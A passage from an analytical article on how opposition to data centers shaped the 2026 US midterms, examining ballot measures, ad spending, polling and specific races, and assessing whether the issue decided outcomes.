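News outlets kept using Gallup's number throughout the campaign. Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election* cited it less than two months before the vote, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cited it the day after. By then the interviews were more than seven months old, and other pollsters had found opposition rising.

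### Protests, petitions and lawsuits

Residents had been fighting data centers for years before Gallup predicted activism, so the prediction was fairly safe. But the activism did spread and become more organized. On April 7, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a large project that President Trump backed, approved a restriction on future data centers by about 2 to 1. The measure requires voter approval for tax incentives but doesn't ban data centers. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that supporters hoped other towns would copy it.

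That spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states for the whole year. In November, more than 40 were on the ballot on a single day. Opponents also held a nationwide protest on July 18, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, which residents put on the ballot by collecting signatures, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages propose charter amendments, and all ten passed. A charter is a city's basic law, so a later council generally can't undo the amendment without another public vote.

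Clark and Halsey reported in February that legal battles were intensifying and that developers and landowners were suing back in places where residents had won. Saline Township settled one such suit in October 2025, within weeks of the developer filing it.

 

Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to limit companies' power to sue towns that reject data centers, according to Particle.news' *Congress Proposes Laws to Shield Communities From Rapid AI Data-Center Buildout*. The bill would also tie federal tax incentives to legally binding agreements on what the community gets.

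### The advertising

Political advertising about data centers grew from almost nothing to a great deal within a few months. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) gives figures from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. By early September, television stations had run 15,000 ads related to data centers, at a cost of $7.6 million. About four fifths of them ran in July and August. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had advertised on the subject online by late September.

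Later estimates are much higher. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about AI or holding tech companies accountable. It found that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Newsweek's estimate of spending against data centers is higher still.

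| Estimate | What it covers | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| AdImpact, reported by MediaPost | Television ads related to data centers, to early September | $7.6 million |
| Tech Oversight | Ads on AI and tech accountability in federal and governors' races, to late October | About $60 million |
| Newsweek | Ads against data centers by Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups | $140 million |

Campaigns do much of their advertising in the last two months, which explains part of the growth. It can't explain why Newsweek's total is more than twice Tech Oversight's, even though Newsweek's covers a narrower subject. One possible reason is that a 30-second ad may attack an opponent over groceries, corruption and data centers, and analysts may differ on whether to count its whole cost.

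Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test a message before they spend heavily on it, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked. Their use of the message is decent evidence that strategists expected it to work. But according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), operatives in both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters.

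AI companies and investors spent heavily too. The best-known group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its major donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the group's network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, with little success. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that such groups struggled to win races despite their spending. The money may still have helped, since a candidate who lost by six points might have lost by eight without it.

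### Ohio, Georgia and Michigan

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign against Senator Jon Husted. Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and one blamed him for a giant data center in Wood County and accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. A memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. Husted sponsored a bill to keep consumers and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require, but it did not pass. Brown won by about five points.

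Brown's position also carried some risk, because many unions support data centers and have considerable influence among Democrats. Ohio AFL-CIO president Tim Burga told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the centers were creating good union jobs in construction, security and maintenance.

Georgia voters elect the five members of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electric rates, so they have a say over their bills that residents at a zoning hearing don't. Democrats won two seats in 2025, after data centers' effect on bills became a major issue. In November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Georgia also elected a Democratic governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a statewide pause in data center construction.

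Abdul El-Sayed, one of the politicians Jasmine Sun interviewed, won a US Senate seat in Michigan. One of his last campaign stops was Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. El-Sayed supported a local moratorium and, Ruddock reports, linked data centers to the cost of living.

In Michigan's 7th congressional district, William Lawrence hadn't planned to make data centers an issue. He told OPB that voters kept raising the subject and that developers had proposed four in the district since he entered the race. In the primary, Lawrence beat two Democrats who were more moderate than him. His account suggests that at least some candidates were following voters on this issue, though a candidate has a reason to claim that.

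### Trump and the Republicans who disagreed

President Trump kept defending data centers throughout the campaign. In August he posted that communities should turn them down only if they want to end up "backwards and poor" (Lumetta, *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*).

Some Republicans had already broken with him. Fortune reported in 2025 that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was worried about unchecked construction and higher electric rates. In Pennsylvania's race for governor, the Republican, Stacy Garrity, took a tougher position than the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro. She promised to pause all data center development, while he wanted data centers to supply their own energy, Pluribus News reports.

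Other Republicans stayed closer to the president and drew attack ads for it. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as more interested in promoting Trump's data centers than in lowering the cost of living. Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, more than almost any other candidate. Graham's loss was one of the biggest surprises of election night.

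### The November 3 ballot measures

CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data center construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided with the restrictions in 40 of them. Mahoney reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Lundry, who built a website to track the results, counted 47 measures and 46 wins for the side that wanted restrictions (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Trapnell used the count of 41 (*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Both found 21 measures in Ohio, so the difference must come from other states. Such counts depend on which measures qualify. One of the 41, in Emporia, Kansas, was about large batteries for storing electricity, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the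 Midterms* (2026).

About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73% of them chose the restrictive side. (Mahoney gives 77%, which in Lundry's figures is the result of the median measure.) The share varied with the kind of measure:

| Kind of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
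| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| A bond requirement in Perry, Ohio | 1 | 87% |

A limit of 25 megawatts leaves room for a typical company-owned data center but keeps out the hyperscale ones.

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but divide more evenly on measures about procedure. He cites a Stockton University poll that fits this: New Jersey voters were split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The ballot results are weaker evidence because only five measures were about procedure, and they were in different towns from the rest. Some voters may also not have realized that those five measures concerned data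 centers.

Harwood's measure was one of the five. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved a large industrial project, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. So the industry's one victory came from roughly 320 people who were voting on a change to the approval process, not on whether they wanted a data center.

Some other votes overruled local officials. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in four decisions. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin.

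The overall 73% nearly matches Gallup's result, in which 72% of the people who took a side were opposed. The match is partly luck, because these were mostly places where people were already upset enough to organize, and national opposition had grown since March. The 2018 and 2022 midterms each drew more than 100 million voters, and if 2026 was similar, only about a quarter of 1% of voters decided on one of these measures.

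The exit polls are a better guide to voters as a whole. NBC News and CBS News each found that 76% opposed a data center in their community, and an Associated Press survey found that about three quarters did. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. Republican opposition was almost the same as in Gallup's March poll, while Democratic opposition was 12 points higher. Gallup interviewed all adults, not only voters, which may explain part of that increase.

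### Did data centers decide any races?

Many voters who opposed data centers apparently did not base their vote on the issue. Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

Polls differed widely on how much the issue mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, Lundry reports, 56% of voters said AI and data centers played a crucial or major role in their choice for Congress, but 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. In an October survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot, only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking the issue 14th out of 15.

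TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points between groups of this size, so the wording mattered. People asked how much an issue influenced them tend to say it had some influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower number, but the random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss.

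Even 33% would be enough to decide a close race. Brown's five-point lead in Ohio would have vanished if 2.5% of voters had switched from him to Husted. If data centers influenced a third of Ohio voters, only about 1 in 13 of those voters would have had to choose Brown over Husted for that reason to account for his lead. The polls don't show whether this happened. Many of the influenced voters must have been Democrats who would have voted for Brown anyway.

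Researchers at the University of Massachusetts suggest in Talking Points Memo that the Democratic victories and the rejection of data centers are related. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a local data center, including 52% of Republicans. They write that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, though the article's headline states as fact that the backlash helped Democrats win.

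Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, makes a similar case about a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. It is hard to separate the effect of data centers from other issues in New Jersey because electric bills there had already jumped in 2025. Voters angry about their bills had reason to vote against the party in power whether or not they lived near a data center.

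Climate Power commissioned an exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The poll doesn't show that this preference changed how they voted, and Democrats were probably ahead on many issues in a year when they won both houses of Congress.

Newsweek compared the defeated incumbents with its own ratings of how strongly members of Congress supported AI. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication, it rated 13 as "boosters." It also says that 60% of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters but names only two, which is 40%. The bigger problem is that Republicans in Congress tend to support data centers, so most Republicans who lost would be boosters even if no voter cared about the issue. Newsweek would need to show that boosters lost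 more often than other Republicans in similar districts. One of the 13 House boosters was Bresnahan, who had tried to protect towns from developers' lawsuits.

Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising, however, tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats less able to distinguish themselves on the issue. Democrats may also have used the issue most in difficult districts, where they would have done worse whatever they advertised. A fair comparison would compare each candidate's result with how the district usually votes.

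Lundry thinks 2026 was an election about affordability and data centers were the part of it voters could see. People can't vote on grocery prices the way they can on a building they expect to raise their electric bill. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said the data centers themselves had. That fits what residents told Sun about secret deals and rushed approvals.

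Gallup was right that supporting a data center had become risky, in that opponents would use it in ads and few voters would approve. The evidence that particular politicians lost their seats because they supported one is mostly circumstantial.

### Moratoriums and state laws

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. Both chambers of its legislature passed an 18-month halt on very large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay, according to *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026). Jay lost its paper mill in 2023, struggled to find another use for the site, and had already approved a data center there. As her objection shows, a statewide moratorium also blocks data centers in towns that want them.

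After the veto, communities turned to local ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. All seven of the Maine measures in Lundry's count passed in November. The state may return to the idea of a statewide pause, because its incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for one.

Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* reports that at least 11 states were considering pausing data center construction that spring. Most of the legislation was less drastic. CBPP, a think tank that studies government budgets, counted more than 300 data center bills in 41 states in 2026, almost double the number in 2025. Several states cut back the tax breaks they had used to attract the industry. South Dakota passed a law that allows local governments to regulate or ban data centers.

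A developer can challenge a local ban in court, as Related Digital did in Saline Township, and a state can take away local governments' power to impose one, as West Virginia has.

### What opponents stopped and what was still being built

By October, public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data center projects, according to the University of Virginia. That is less than the $156 billion reported for 2025 alone or the $130 billion for the first three months of 2026. A running total can't fall, so these figures must cover different periods or use different rules for what counts as blocked.

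Wilmington shows how hard the counting is. Its voters overturned the rezonings after the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart, so the vote stopped no active project. But the residents' campaign may have helped end the deal months earlier. Anyone keeping a tally also has to decide how to count a project that moves to another county, where the company may spend the same money a year later.

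Construction has continued on a large scale. In the autumn, Atmos reported more than 1,500 data centers in development, about the same number Pew had given in April. Even if each of Lundry's 46 successful measures had stopped a separate project, together they would have stopped only about 3% of that number. Building trades union members are working on a huge number of very large sites, according to PBS, and their locals are rushing to recruit apprentices.

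Aging power grids and long waits for a connection are also slowing the industry down. Clark and Halsey argued in February that these were a far greater risk to it than angry residents. They wrote before most of the rise in opposition and the November votes, so the balance may have shifted since. But developers can look for another town if one turns them away, whereas they need electricity wherever they build.
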